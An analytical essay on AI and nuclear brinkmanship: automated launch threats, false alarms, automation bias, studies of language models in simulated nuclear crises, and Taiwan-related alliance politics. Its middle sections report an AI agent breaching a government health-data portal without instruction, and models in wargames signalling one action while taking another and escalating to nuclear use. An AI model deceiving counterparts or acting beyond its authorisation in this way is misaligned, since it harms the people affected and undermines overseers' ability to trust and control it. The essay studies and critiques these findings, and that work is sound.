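Suppose a target will accept up to a 25% risk of disaster before it gives way, as in the earlier example of *r\**. It thinks a human leader is only 5% likely to carry out a nuclear threat, so it defies him. If he hands control of the launch to a machine and the target raises its estimate to 60%, it yields.

The target does not have to be sure that the machine exists. Suppose it expects a real machine to fire 95% of the time and a bluffing leader to act 5% of the time. The risk it perceives reaches 25% when it sees about a 22% chance that the machine is real. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) make the same argument without the numbers in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*. They add that this gives governments a reason to bluff, which should make rivals more sceptical of any announcement of such a machine.

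The machine can also launch by mistake. If the chance of a false launch is 0.2% a day and the leader leaves the system on for 30 days, the chance of disaster is 1 − 0.998³⁰, or about 5.8%, even if the target does everything the leader asks. Over a year the chance rises to about 52%, so a machine this unreliable might help with a short-term demand but would be a terrible way to deter a rival for years.

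A leader who would also accept a 25% risk could leave the machine on for about 143 days. But with the much larger loss from nuclear war used earlier, the leader would accept a risk of only about 0.3% and would have to switch the machine off after one day. The target would also accept less risk, so it would already have yielded to the 5% human threat. Automation therefore helps only in the fairly narrow range of cases where the target would defy a person but not a machine, and the leader can tolerate the risk of a false launch.

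Nobody knows the false-launch rate for a system like this. According to Podvig (2025), Soviet designers wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic asteroid collision. Proving that a system meets such a standard is much harder than setting it. Horowitz told Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, that engineers would have to train an AI warning system entirely on simulated data, since no country has attacked another with nuclear missiles.

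Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of a false launch might itself push a target to back down. This works only if the leader will switch the machine off in return. If the machine stays on either way, the target faces the same 5.8% accident risk whether it resists or complies, so that risk gives it no reason to comply. But if the leader can switch the machine off after a concession, the target may think he can also do so at the last minute without one.

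### Would it work in a blockade of Taiwan?

The experiments do not show how Americans would respond to China. A Chinese nuclear threat over Taiwan might be less believable than a Russian one over Estonia, because Beijing has long promised not to use nuclear weapons first. However, the United States has no treaty commitment to defend Taiwan, as Britain does to defend Estonia, so Washington might find it easier to back down.

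Schwartz and Horowitz also leave conventional weapons to later research. The obvious precedent for these is a minefield. In May 1972 President Nixon had aircraft mine the North Vietnamese port of Haiphong and announced that the mines would activate after three days, giving foreign ships time to leave. Shipping almost stopped. The mines left it to a Soviet freighter's captain to decide whether to sail into them, so no American captain had to decide whether to sink the ship. Everyone could see that the threat was real, and Nixon could not have cancelled it just by giving an order.

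China could mine the approaches to Taiwan's ports in the same way. It could instead surround the island with armed uncrewed boats and announce that they would automatically attack any ship without Chinese permission. An American commander could see the boats but couldn't inspect their software to check whether the threat was real. Horowitz and his co-authors compare this problem to tearing out the steering wheel but being unable to throw it out of the window.

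Beijing could try to prove the point by letting the boats destroy a target ship without an operator, but that would not show that they would fire on an American destroyer. It could publish the code, but American engineers would then look for ways to fool the boats, and nobody outside China could check that the boats were running the published version.

China would find it even harder to convince Washington that nobody could switch the boats off. A blockading navy needs to let some ships through, inspect others and change the rules as negotiations proceed. That requires a radio link, which an officer could also use to order the boats to hold their fire. If China cut the link to prove its commitment, it could no longer tighten or loosen the blockade, and that flexibility is much of a blockade's appeal. A timer might partly solve the problem by making the boats ignore all orders for 48 hours,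 but if China announced that it had set one, Washington would still have to trust that claim.

Automation would also add less to a conventional threat, which is easier to believe. Chinese leaders could plausibly order an attack on a cargo ship, so automating that threat would not make it much more believable. Automation might add more to a threat against an American warship, since Beijing would have good reason to hesitate before sinking one.

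Even then, leaders would have to choose what to do after the first shot. Suppose Washington is certain that the boats will fire on its escorts, and thinks there is a 20% chance that this leads to a disastrous war. If it is willing to accept a 25% risk, it would send the escorts anyway, even though it fully believes the threat. In the nuclear case, however, the machine's first shot may itself be the disaster.

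Mistakes would do less damage, as Schwartz and Horowitz point out in their 2026 article, but they could happen far more often. If 50 boats each had a 0.2% chance per day of attacking the wrong ship, China should expect about three mistaken attacks in 30 days. One might hit a Japanese tanker, and Beijing would have to explain an attack it had not intended.

The United States could try the tactic too. It could announce that its escorts would keep their defensive guns on automatic, so that they would fire on anything approaching fast. This threat would be much easier to believe than a promise that American drones would automatically attack an invasion fleet. Navies already use such guns, and a captain has an obvious reason to leave them on automatic. The drone promise would be hard to believe because it would end strategic ambiguity and mean that an automated attack could bring the United States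 into a war with China.

### Why leaders might refuse

Leaders generally dislike limiting their own options, and Schwartz and Horowitz accept that most would be unlikely to automate a nuclear launch. A president or party leader who has spent decades gaining power has little wish to leave the most important decision of his life to a program. The Soviet record supports this. Moscow had the command missiles, the sensors and a written proposal to switch to automatic retaliation and tell the enemy it had done so, but Podvig finds that the idea lacked support among the leadership. Beijing and Washington have both said that people will keep control of nuclear weapons.

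The objection is weaker for a leader who is losing a war. If a Chinese invasion of Taiwan were failing and Xi Jinping thought defeat would end his rule, he might accept an extra 6% chance of disaster. The MPs' answers suggest that politicians may worry less than voters about accidents, though the MPs were judging a Russian system, not deciding whether to build one.

A leader might prefer to announce that the machine is in charge while secretly keeping a way to stop it. He would get some of the credibility of an automated threat without giving up control, provided that his own forces understood the arrangement and the override worked. But American and Chinese leaders both know how tempting this is, so each might assume that the other had kept an override, and cross the line expecting someone to use it.

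## Machine error and machine advice in a crisis

An override is useful only if the leader knows when to use it. Brinkmanship depends on leaders being able to stop when the rival gives way or the danger grows too great. To do that, they need a fairly accurate picture of events and sensible advice about what to do next, and military staffs increasingly rely on software for both. A warning system could report an attack that isn't happening, or an AI adviser could recommend further escalation when the leader ought to stop.

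### The false alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system called Oko reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on watch south of Moscow, had a few minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He reported a malfunction. He later said that a real American attack was unlikely to start with only five missiles, and that he did not fully trust the new system. Ground radars detected nothing, and investigators eventually attributed the false alarm to sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

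Horowitz probably overstates the danger when he writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that nuclear war could easily have resulted if Petrov had believed the machine. Under the Soviet procedure that Podvig reconstructed, a warning alone could not trigger a launch, and Petrov's superiors could have seen that the radars did not confirm the satellite warning. But it was a bad time for a mistake. A Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, and the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, was seriously ill. If Petrov had reported an attack, Moscow might have put its forces on higher alert, and Washington would then have had to interpret alarming signals too.

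Tension also makes a false alarm easier to believe. Suppose a warning system detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on 0.1% of days. In calm times, leaders might put the chance of an attack on any given day at 1 in 100,000. An alarm then raises their estimate to only about 1%, because nearly all alarms are false. If a crisis has already convinced them that the daily chance is 1 in 100, the same alarm raises it to about 91%. A government that goes to the brink wants its rival to think war is possible, and if it succeeds, the rival will also be more likely to believe a false alarm from a faulty satellite.

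### Trusting software too much or too little

Petrov was right to distrust his computer, but other operators have wrongly trusted a machine or wrongly rejected its advice. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly jets and killed three airmen. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) traces the deaths partly to an error in an automated identification system and partly to units that relied on its automatic settings out of habit. In 1988, the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

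Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Japan, to see who is most likely to trust software too much. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of its wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice from either an AI system or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. People with the least background in AI changed their answer on an AI's advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. People seem to trust AI more when they know a little about it, and to check its advice more when they know a lot. These figures include people who changed to the right answer, so they measure willingness to follow the AI rather than how often it misled people.

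The later study does measure mistakes. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, did the same task, and Kahn and her co-authors compared them with 702 people of similar age from the original survey who had been to university. In the easier rounds, where anyone who looked carefully could find the right answer, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%. Those percentages are of all trials, including ones in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the civilians 18.2%. Both groups rejected good advice in about 45% of all trials.

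This is encouraging, since it suggests that officers need not simply approve whatever a machine recommends. But the cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right against 52% for the civilians, and the civilians had taken the survey in 2022. The analysis adjusted for practice scores, but it cannot show whether training explains the difference. The cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answers when they learned that an adviser had undergone extensive testing. That is sensible if the description is true, but it would mislead a careful officer if a contractor had oversold the system.

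A more reliable machine can make the problem worse. Kahn and her colleagues cite a review of earlier research which found that people made more errors of this kind when an aid was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A good early-warning system might be right every day for ten years before its first serious mistake, and by then its crew may have stopped checking it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that automation bias persists with newer AI tools, and that its strength depends on the task, the interface and whether users are accountable for the result. One remedy it discusses is to make users think slowly and deliberately, but there is little time for that during a missile warning.

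In Horowitz's model, people at first trust a new technology too much. After some accidents they trust it too little, even though it has improved, and their expectations match its performance only once they have more experience with it. His example of the second period is the American Civil War, when Union generals preferred muzzle-loading rifles although better breech-loading ones were available. An officer in the first period might accept a false warning because a computer issued it, while an officer in the second might ignore software that had correctly identified a warning as false.

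Horowitz presents this as a simplified model, and not every technology follows it. Armies kept the same rifles for decades, but developers can replace an AI model within months, so officers may never get the long experience with one system that his third period requires, or they may carry their trust over to an update that behaves differently. He adds that slightly undertrusting a system that warns of nuclear attack might be healthy.

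### How better warning could buy time

The same technology could also make a false alarm less dangerous. A missile fired from a submarine might arrive in 12 minutes. If analysts need five minutes to work out what the sensors have detected and software needs one, leaders have 11 minutes to decide instead of seven. Horowitz argues that the extra time could relieve the pressure to retaliate hastily against an attack that isn't real. A government that fears losing its second-strike forces would gain the most from the extra time.

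Comparing sensors could help even more than speed. If a second, independent system with the same accuracy detected nothing during the crisis described above, the chance that the attack is real would drop from 91% to about 9%. Petrov's radars eventually provided this kind of check, and software could do it in seconds. The benefit depends on the two systems failing for different reasons. If one program processes the data from both, a single flaw or hacker could cause the same error in each.

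Armed forces are usually cautious about nuclear weapons, which should help here, but Horowitz worries that confidence in the software could lead them to cut the number of watch officers or remove them entirely. A rival could also use up the extra minutes by deploying faster missiles. AI seems safest when it is used to find reasons to doubt an alarm. If it wrongly dismisses a real attack, a country with secure nuclear forces can still retaliate later, but nobody can recall missiles launched because a reflection was mistaken for an attack.

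### Software that acts without orders

A warning system can misread what a rival has done, and an AI agent, meaning software that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, can do something its own side never intended. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal holding data from Medicare, the public health insurance system. The government did not find out until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

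The news broke during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. In The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026), Cory Alpert argued that the breach raised for the first time the prospect of AI systems taking hostile actions with no political decision behind them. Computer worms have spread far beyond their makers' targets for decades, so that prospect is not completely new. But an AI agent can choose its own route to a goal instead of repeating what its author wrote, as a worm does, so its owner may be unable to predict which systems it will enter or explain afterwards why it entered them.

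As an American ally, Australia had little reason to suspect a deliberate attack. Suppose instead that an American company's agent had entered a server belonging to China's coast guard during the naval build-up of November 2026. Chinese investigators might trace the intrusion to a data centre in the United States. They would then know where the agent was running, but not whether the US government had ordered the intrusion, quietly allowed it or known nothing about it. Washington would deny responsibility in all three cases, so Beijing would learn little from the denial.

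The delay may be as serious as the uncertainty. Kennedy's wait of an hour and a quarter for news of the stray U-2 was dangerously long, and Australia waited about three months. The public part of the Cuban missile crisis lasted less than a week, so a crisis could begin and end before a company realised that its software had helped cause it. A channel between governments for reporting incidents would not help if the agent's owner had not yet noticed the incident.

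If unintended breaches become common, a state that deliberately attacked a rival's network can blame a stray agent, and the rival will find it harder to believe the next government that truthfully reports an accident. One minor breach in a friendly country is weak evidence that these problems would lead to war, because states tolerate a great deal of hacking without using force. The danger is greater if an agent gets into a network used for early warning or military command, where an intrusion looks like preparation for an attack.

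### Early experiments with AI advisers

AI can influence a crisis without controlling any weapons. An officer can ask a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, what a rival is likely to do next or which responses to present to a president. Researchers have tested how such models behave by having them make decisions in imaginary crises.

In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models run eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. In each run, one model played all eight countries, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. Elbaum and Panter, who later reused the design, report in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) that all five models Rivera's team tested escalated at first, sometimes suddenly, and that none had de-escalated by the end. But peaceful actions were still more common than escalation,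 and violent or nuclear ones were rare outliers, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues made a more useful comparison by giving language models and national security experts the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) quotes their main finding, that the models' responses "can be more aggressive" and changed significantly with the scenario. Some summaries overstate this as a general rule. The results were early, and the models tested are now several generations old.

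### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

The most detailed study so far is by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. That made 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn worked like this:

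1. Both models wrote an assessment of the situation and of how honest and determined the other side was.
2. Each predicted what the other would do.
3. Each chose a signal, which was what it said it would do, and an action, which could be different. Neither could see the other's choice.
4. The game revealed both actions, and the side that had escalated further gained territory. A large enough lead won the game.
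5. If an action was at the nuclear level, there was a 5 to 15% chance that the game would replace it with a more extreme one. Only the side that had suffered the accident knew that it was an accident.

The models had 30 actions to choose from. Eight were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. No model ever chose one, even when it was losing, though losing models sometimes became less violent. The most conciliatory action any model chose was to return its forces to where they had started, which accounted for about 7% of actions.

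Nine of the games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. In the other twelve, the scenario set a deadline of 12 to 20 turns and whoever held more territory at that point won. The deadlines almost reversed the results:

| Model | Wins against other models, no deadline | Wins against other models, with deadline | Share of its games in which it crossed the nuclear-use threshold | How often its action matched its signal |
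|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 72% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 50% |

GPT-5.2 crossed the nuclear-use threshold in every game with a deadline, but without one it was so restrained that its opponents learned to exploit its restraint. Claude was far ahead on turn 11 of one 12-turn game and took GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won. Claude used deception differently, usually doing what it had announced when little was at stake but usually going further than it had signaled once the crisis approached the nuclear level.

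News reports have differed on whether 95% of the games involved nuclear threats or nuclear use. The paper gives 95% for both. Both sides made nuclear threats or preparations in 20 of the 21 games, and at least one side did so in every game. Payne also counts tactical nuclear use, meaning limited strikes, in 20 games. King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), probably added to the confusion, because its headline gives the figure for threats and it quotes Payne on nuclear use further down.

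The figure for nuclear use may be slightly too high, because Payne counts every action at or above the level of a limited nuclear strike, and two of the higher levels are only threats to destroy cities. A model that went straight to such a threat would apparently count as having used a nuclear weapon. Payne mentions three cases of a model making such a threat before anyone had crossed the nuclear threshold. Full-scale nuclear war was much rarer. It occurred three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because the accident rule escalated an already extreme choice by GPT-5.2.

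The most important results for brinkmanship concern threats and accidents. Only about a quarter of nuclear-level actions led the opponent to de-escalate on the next turn. The share was lower still after actions above the nuclear-use threshold (Payne gives 18% in one place and 14% in another). Accidents happened in 86% of the games, yet no model ever told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, even though its instructions included this as an option to consider. Opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. In Cuba, Arkhipov calmed a crisis by realising that the other side did not mean what it seemed to mean, which no model did in these games.

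### How far to believe the results

The rules explain some of this behaviour. Territory went to the side that escalated further, so a model that made a concession lost territory and got nothing in return. A bargain like the one that ended the Cuban missile crisis was impossible, because the game had no way to trade one concession for another. Some instructions also strongly encouraged war. In one scenario, they told both sides that whoever struck first would probably survive and whoever hesitated would face annihilation. A human player who wanted to win might have behaved similarly, and Payne had no human players for comparison.

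The sample is also small. If deadlines had made no difference to GPT-5.2, the chance that all six of its wins would come in games with deadlines would have been about 3%. That makes the reversal worth taking seriously, but the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, including the one about striking first, and Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the scenarios. All three companies have also since released newer models, as he expected.

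A much larger study is less alarming. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 situations written by experts. They varied the wording and the country the model was advising, and asked every question five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers. These were single multiple-choice questions about real states, with no opponent and no game to win. In the questions about escalation, every model recommended using a nuclear weapon less than 2% of the time. They recommended nuclear threats more often, 8 to 22% of the time depending on the model.

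GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so the choice of models cannot fully explain the difference. Repetition explains part of it. If a model chose nuclear use 1.5% of the time, a 20-turn game between two such models would have about a 45% chance of at least one nuclear strike. That is still less than half of Payne's figure, so the rest probably comes from the opponent, the deadlines and the reward for winning. A real crisis has an opponent and often a deadline, so Payne's game is more realistic in some ways than a questionnaire, although leaders in a real crisis also lose if both countries are destroyed.

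Jensen and colleagues also found that the models often gave different answers to the same question, a problem that matters more for everyday use. All five answers matched for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24%, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something non-nuclear in others. A staff officer who asked once would see a single confident recommendation and would not know that asking again might produce a different one.

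The models also gave different advice to different countries, recommending a nuclear threat or strike in an average of 31% of answers for North Korea and about 10% for the United States. Some of this difference may reflect real policy, because a quarter of the answers for China in a follow-up test mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. According to Jensen and colleagues, the 2026 study that quotes Lamparth found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. American and Chinese officers could therefore ask the same model about the same crisis and get different advice.

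### Making the advice less aggressive

If behaviour depends so much on how people use a model, they can also use it more carefully. Elbaum and Panter tested this in Rivera's game with Mistral-7B, a small model whose makers had done little to train it to avoid harmful answers. They changed either a setting called temperature, which controls how random the answers are, or the instructions:

| Change | Effect on average escalation score |
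|---|---|
| Temperature reduced from 1 to 0.5 | 38% lower |
| Temperature reduced from 1 to 0.01 | 48% lower |
| Short summary of research on escalation added | 8% lower |
| Model told to weigh its goals against unwanted reactions | 28% lower |
| Model told to think about ways to de-escalate | 57% lower |

Nuclear attacks disappeared when the model was instructed to think about de-escalation. The paper concludes that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. This conclusion goes further than the evidence, which comes from one small model, one peaceful starting scenario and ten runs of each version. The countries also still escalated over the 14 days, though less.

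A lower score does not necessarily mean better advice. An adviser that always recommends restraint would score well but could lose every dispute, as GPT-5.2 did in Payne's games without deadlines. A consistent model is not necessarily safe either. In Jensen's study, Gemini gave the most consistent answers about escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often. If adding one sentence to a model's instructions can halve its aggression, adding a different one could presumably increase it. Whoever writes the instructions is therefore making a policy decision, possibly without realising it.

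### Advice is different from launch authority

In the earlier example with *w* = 30 and *d* = 90, a leader who thinks the rival has a 50% chance of giving way accepts a risk of up to about 14%. If the true chance is 25%, roughly the rate at which opponents backed off in Payne's games, the limit should be about 8%. An AI adviser that overestimated the chance that a threat would work could therefore lead a government to accept almost twice the risk it would with an accurate estimate, even if the adviser never mentioned nuclear weapons.

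Staffs that use these models in a crisis should ask the same question many times and show the commander how much the answers vary. Jensen and colleagues recommend repeated runs for researchers, and the reasons apply even more strongly to a headquarters. The deadline results suggest asking both with and without a time limit, because an officer may include one without thinking. Since Payne's models never volunteered a concession, staffs should ask specifically what each side could offer and how the rival could back down without humiliation. It would also help to ask what the evidence would look like if the latest incident had been an accident.

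None of these experiments shows what would happen if a model controlled real weapons, because the models had only the information researchers gave them and their choices had no consequences outside the game. Payne notes that nobody is proposing to let language models make nuclear decisions, and Jensen and his co-authors list seven of the nine nuclear-armed states as having said that humans will stay in control. Good scores in such tests would not justify giving up that control, because GPT-5.2 looked harmless until it had a deadline. But a promise that humans will give the order covers only the last step, and a president with ten minutes left to decide could still be relying on software for both the alarm and the list of possible responses.

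## What the rivalry means for Taiwan, US allies and Southeast Asia

The leader with ten minutes to decide would be American or Chinese, but many of the people closest to the danger would be Taiwanese, Japanese or Filipino. A government that relies on a stronger ally fears both entrapment, being dragged into a war it does not want, and abandonment, being left to face an enemy alone. Glenn Snyder argued in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984) that guarding against one of these risks usually makes the other worse. For example, if Japan lets American missile units onto its southern islands, Washington becomes less likely to abandon it, but the islands become targets.

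Brinkmanship worsens both fears because the patron decides how much risk to run, and the ally shares that risk. Suppose a dispute is worth 30 to Washington, which would lose 90 in a disaster. By the formula for *r\**, Washington will accept a risk of up to 25%. An ally might care equally about the dispute but lose 270 in a disaster, because the missiles would land on its cities. Its limit is 10%, so if Washington runs a 20% risk, the ally is in a crisis it would not have chosen.

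The mismatch can also run the other way. If the dispute is worth 10 to Washington and 90 to the ally, Washington's limit is 10% and the ally's is 25%. Washington will then give way while the ally still wants to hold out. Since no ally knows exactly how much Washington cares, the same ally can fear entrapment at one time and abandonment at another.

Patrons similarly worry about reckless allies, as Eisenhower did about Chiang Kai-shek. The political scientist Michael Beckley looked for cases between 1948 and 2010 in which an alliance pulled the United States into a conflict, and found only five, all ambiguous. Two were crises over Taiwan.

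### Taiwan after the Shenzhen meeting

Taiwan has no defence treaty with the United States, so its greater fear is abandonment. It had new reason to worry on 24 September 2026, when Xi Jinping visited the White House and urged Trump to "adhere to the correct position of opposing Taiwan independence", as Gan and Jiang (2026) report in *Xi Jinping pushes Trump to 'oppose' Taiwan independence in rare call*. Washington usually says it "does not support" independence, but a government that opposes independence would be expected to work against it. Jennifer Welch, a former White House official for China and Taiwan, told Gan and Jiang that Beijing would use any such change in wording to undermine Taiwan's confidence in American support.

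Xi reportedly pressed Trump to further delay a $14 billion arms package, according to Focus Taiwan's *Support for Taiwan self-defense, freedom aligned with international interests* (2026). Taiwan's deputy foreign minister Chen Ming-chi responded that American officials had confirmed their policy was unchanged and that Trump had kept to strategic ambiguity. Some Taiwanese feared that Washington and Beijing would jointly manage the island. Chen called this a Chinese aim with no action behind it, in Newtalk's *川習會後美中共管台灣？* (2026).

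Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese account, reports that Xi told Trump the United States should "do the right thing" on Taiwan and avoid major disruptions to relations, and that Trump replied that the United States does not support "Taiwan independence". AsiaOne's *China's Xi says US should do 'right thing' on Taiwan* (2026) notes that the Chinese account did not mention arms sales, which Beijing has repeatedly demanded that Washington end.

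Xi therefore got less than he had asked for in September. Earlier US administrations, including Biden's, used the same words, but the State Department removed them from a fact sheet in February 2025. In China News Service's *学者：中美建构建设性战略稳定关系* (2026), the Chinese scholar Bao Chengke said the current administration was formally stating the position for the first time.

Taipei handled the news awkwardly. Hours before the Chinese account appeared, Taiwan's government had said the island was not the focus of the talks, according to Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* (2026). The next day Chiu Chui-cheng, the mainland affairs minister, said initial checks had found the reports "not factual" and Washington should explain what was said. His comments appear in *特朗普明确表态不支持“台独”，引发岛内震动* (2026), by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, which is hostile to Taiwan's governing party. Taiwan has reason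 to worry whether or not Chiu was right, because either Beijing had misreported an American president's words about Taiwan or Taipei did not know what Washington had told Beijing.

Taiwan's opposition accepted the Chinese account without question. Hsiao Hsu-tsen, a vice-chairman of the Kuomintang (KMT), the main opposition party, called Trump's statement a warning to the government and argued for dialogue with Beijing. Chang Kuo-cheng, a professor at Taipei Medical University, worried more about American actions, citing delayed arms sales and the obstacles President Lai had met in trying to pass through the United States.

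Beijing is also looking for action. On 25 November its Taiwan Affairs Office asked Washington to put "does not support" into practice, according to China National Radio's *国台办：中美元首会晤作出两国关系新战略指引* (2026). Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told China News Service that the tests would be arms sales, official contacts and military activity. The $14 billion package will therefore be better evidence of American policy than Trump's sentence was. Sun also argued that the statement makes Taiwanese leaders less likely to misjudge how far Washington would back them. That could prevent a crisis, but Beijing may also push harder if it thinks Washington cares less about Taiwan.

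### Taiwan's drones and its first decision

Taiwan hosts no US bases. It has bought American attack drones, including the Altius and the Switchblade, and ordered four MQ-9B surveillance drones. It also wants to build large numbers of its own drones, but the government does not control the legislature, and the two argued over funding for much of 2026. *Taiwan expands drone defense plans as lawmakers boost funding support* (Chuang, 2026) describes how lawmakers cut the special defence budget. Focus Taiwan covered the later steps in *Cabinet proposes US$6.6 billion special budget for domestic drones* (2026), *Legislature passes drone procurement bill with US$7.56 billion spending cap* (2026) and *Cabinet proposes US$19.12 billion supplementary budget* (2026).

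| When, in 2026 | What happened | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Before mid-June | The legislature cut the Cabinet's eight-year special defence budget | From NT$1.25 trillion to NT$780 billion |
| 18 June | The Cabinet proposed a six-year bill for Taiwanese-made drones, to replace money lost in the cut | NT$210 billion |
| 27 August | The legislature passed the opposition's version of a drone bill | Cap of NT$240 billion, with more if lawmakers agree |
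| 3 September | The Cabinet requested a supplementary budget | NT$607.6 billion, of which NT$145.7 billion was for drones and air defence that lawmakers had earlier rejected |

The August vote left the six-year drone programme uncertain, even though it looks like a victory for drones, according to *Taiwan drone bill dispute leaves NT$240 billion procurement plan in limbo* (Chuang, 2026). Even the full NT$240 billion would come to about US$1.3 billion a year. The dispute also affects the risk that the United States will abandon Taiwan, because Americans who doubt that the island is worth defending can point to a legislature that keeps cutting the defence budget.

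Taiwan's hardest choice in the first hours of a crisis might be how to respond to a ship inspection rather than an invasion. A Chinese coast guard ship could order a gas tanker bound for Taiwan to stop for inspection while drones circle overhead. Taiwan stores less than two weeks' supply of natural gas, which generates about half its electricity. Taipei could send its own coast guard, put uncrewed boats between the two ships or wait for Washington. If a Taiwanese boat fires first, Washington has an excuse to stay out, but if Taipei waits, the tanker's captain will probably obey, and the next inspection will be easier for China.

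### Japan, the Philippines, Australia and South Korea

Taiwan tries to persuade its neighbours that a conflict would endanger them too. In September its Mainland Affairs Council warned that Chinese patrols east of the island threatened Japan and the Philippines, according to yam News' *訪美大放厥詞言論不實錯誤敘事* (2026). Whether those governments agree will matter from the first day of a conflict, because much of the American force near Taiwan operates from their territory.

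In December 2025, Japan's cabinet approved about ¥100 billion for SHIELD, a coastal defence network of uncrewed aircraft, boats and submarines due by March 2028. The United States flies MQ-9 and Triton surveillance drones from Kadena on Okinawa. Since November 2022, American and Japanese analysts have worked together at Yokota, near Tokyo, to study data from drones and other surveillance sources.

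Under a 1960 agreement, Washington must consult Tokyo before launching combat operations from Japanese bases for any purpose except defending Japan. If fighting began near Taiwan, Japan's prime minister might have an hour or two to approve the first American sorties. Approval would make Kadena, the US air base on Okinawa, a likely target, while refusal could wreck the alliance. Beijing might consider Japan involved even before the prime minister answered if a drone from Kadena had collected tracking data on a Chinese ship that an American missile later hit.

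The Philippines is buying less but hosts some of the most provocative weapons. The United States has given the Philippine navy small MANTAS T-12 uncrewed boats, and in January 2024 Manila approved a ten-year military modernisation plan worth about $35 billion, mostly for conventional equipment. Since April 2024 the US Army has kept a Typhon launcher in the country that can fire Tomahawk missiles far enough to reach mainland China. In 2025 US Marines took the NMESIS anti-ship missile system to the Batanes islands, between Luzon and Taiwan. Its launcher is an uncrewed truck that operators steer remotely.

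President Ferdinand Marcos Jr acknowledged in August 2025 that geography would make it impossible for the Philippines to stay out of a war over Taiwan. In the first hours of such a war, he would have to decide whether US forces could fire from Batanes. He would also have to consider the more than 150,000 Filipinos who work in Taiwan, whose return home Beijing could help or hinder.

Australia is much farther away. Around 2020, *Contained, Enplaned and Restrained* criticized Australian commentators for focusing too much on geography and crewed aircraft and too little on AI, either as a threat or as something Australia needed. That criticism is now partly out of date. In September 2025, Australia signed a five-year, A$1.7 billion contract for Ghost Shark, a large autonomous submarine. Three months later, it committed about A$1.4 billion more to Ghost Bat, an uncrewed combat aircraft that had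 just shot down a target drone with an air-to-air missile.

The article is still right that the debate tends to separate technology from strategy. Pine Gap, a joint intelligence base near Alice Springs, receives signals from American satellites and helps to detect missile launches. Its staff would probably be contributing to a war over Taiwan before Australia's cabinet met. In July 2025 Pat Conroy, the defence industry minister, refused to promise forces for any conflict and said the government of the day would decide. But turning off Pine Gap would be much harder than declining to send ships, because it would deprive an ally of intelligence and missile warnings during a battle.

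South Korea's main worry is North Korea. Its defence budget for 2026 is about 65.9 trillion won. It plans to have its first two uncrewed reconnaissance boats by 2027, and its defence ministry wants to train 500,000 "drone warriors", roughly its entire active force. The United States keeps about 28,500 troops in South Korea and has based a squadron of MQ-9 drones at Kunsan, on the coast facing China, since September 2025. South Korea, Japan and the United States share missile-warning data in real time.

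In 2006 Seoul agreed to respect Washington's wish to use American forces stationed in South Korea elsewhere, and Washington agreed to respect Seoul's wish not to enter a regional conflict against its people's will. The two governments have never had to work out how these promises fit together. If American aircraft left Kunsan for Taiwan, Seoul would face entrapment and abandonment at once, because it would fear Chinese retaliation for letting them go and a North Korean attack while they were away. China has retaliated before. After Seoul accepted an American missile defence battery in 2016, China punished South Korean companies and stopped group tours to the country.

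### When an ally's drone sinks a Chinese one

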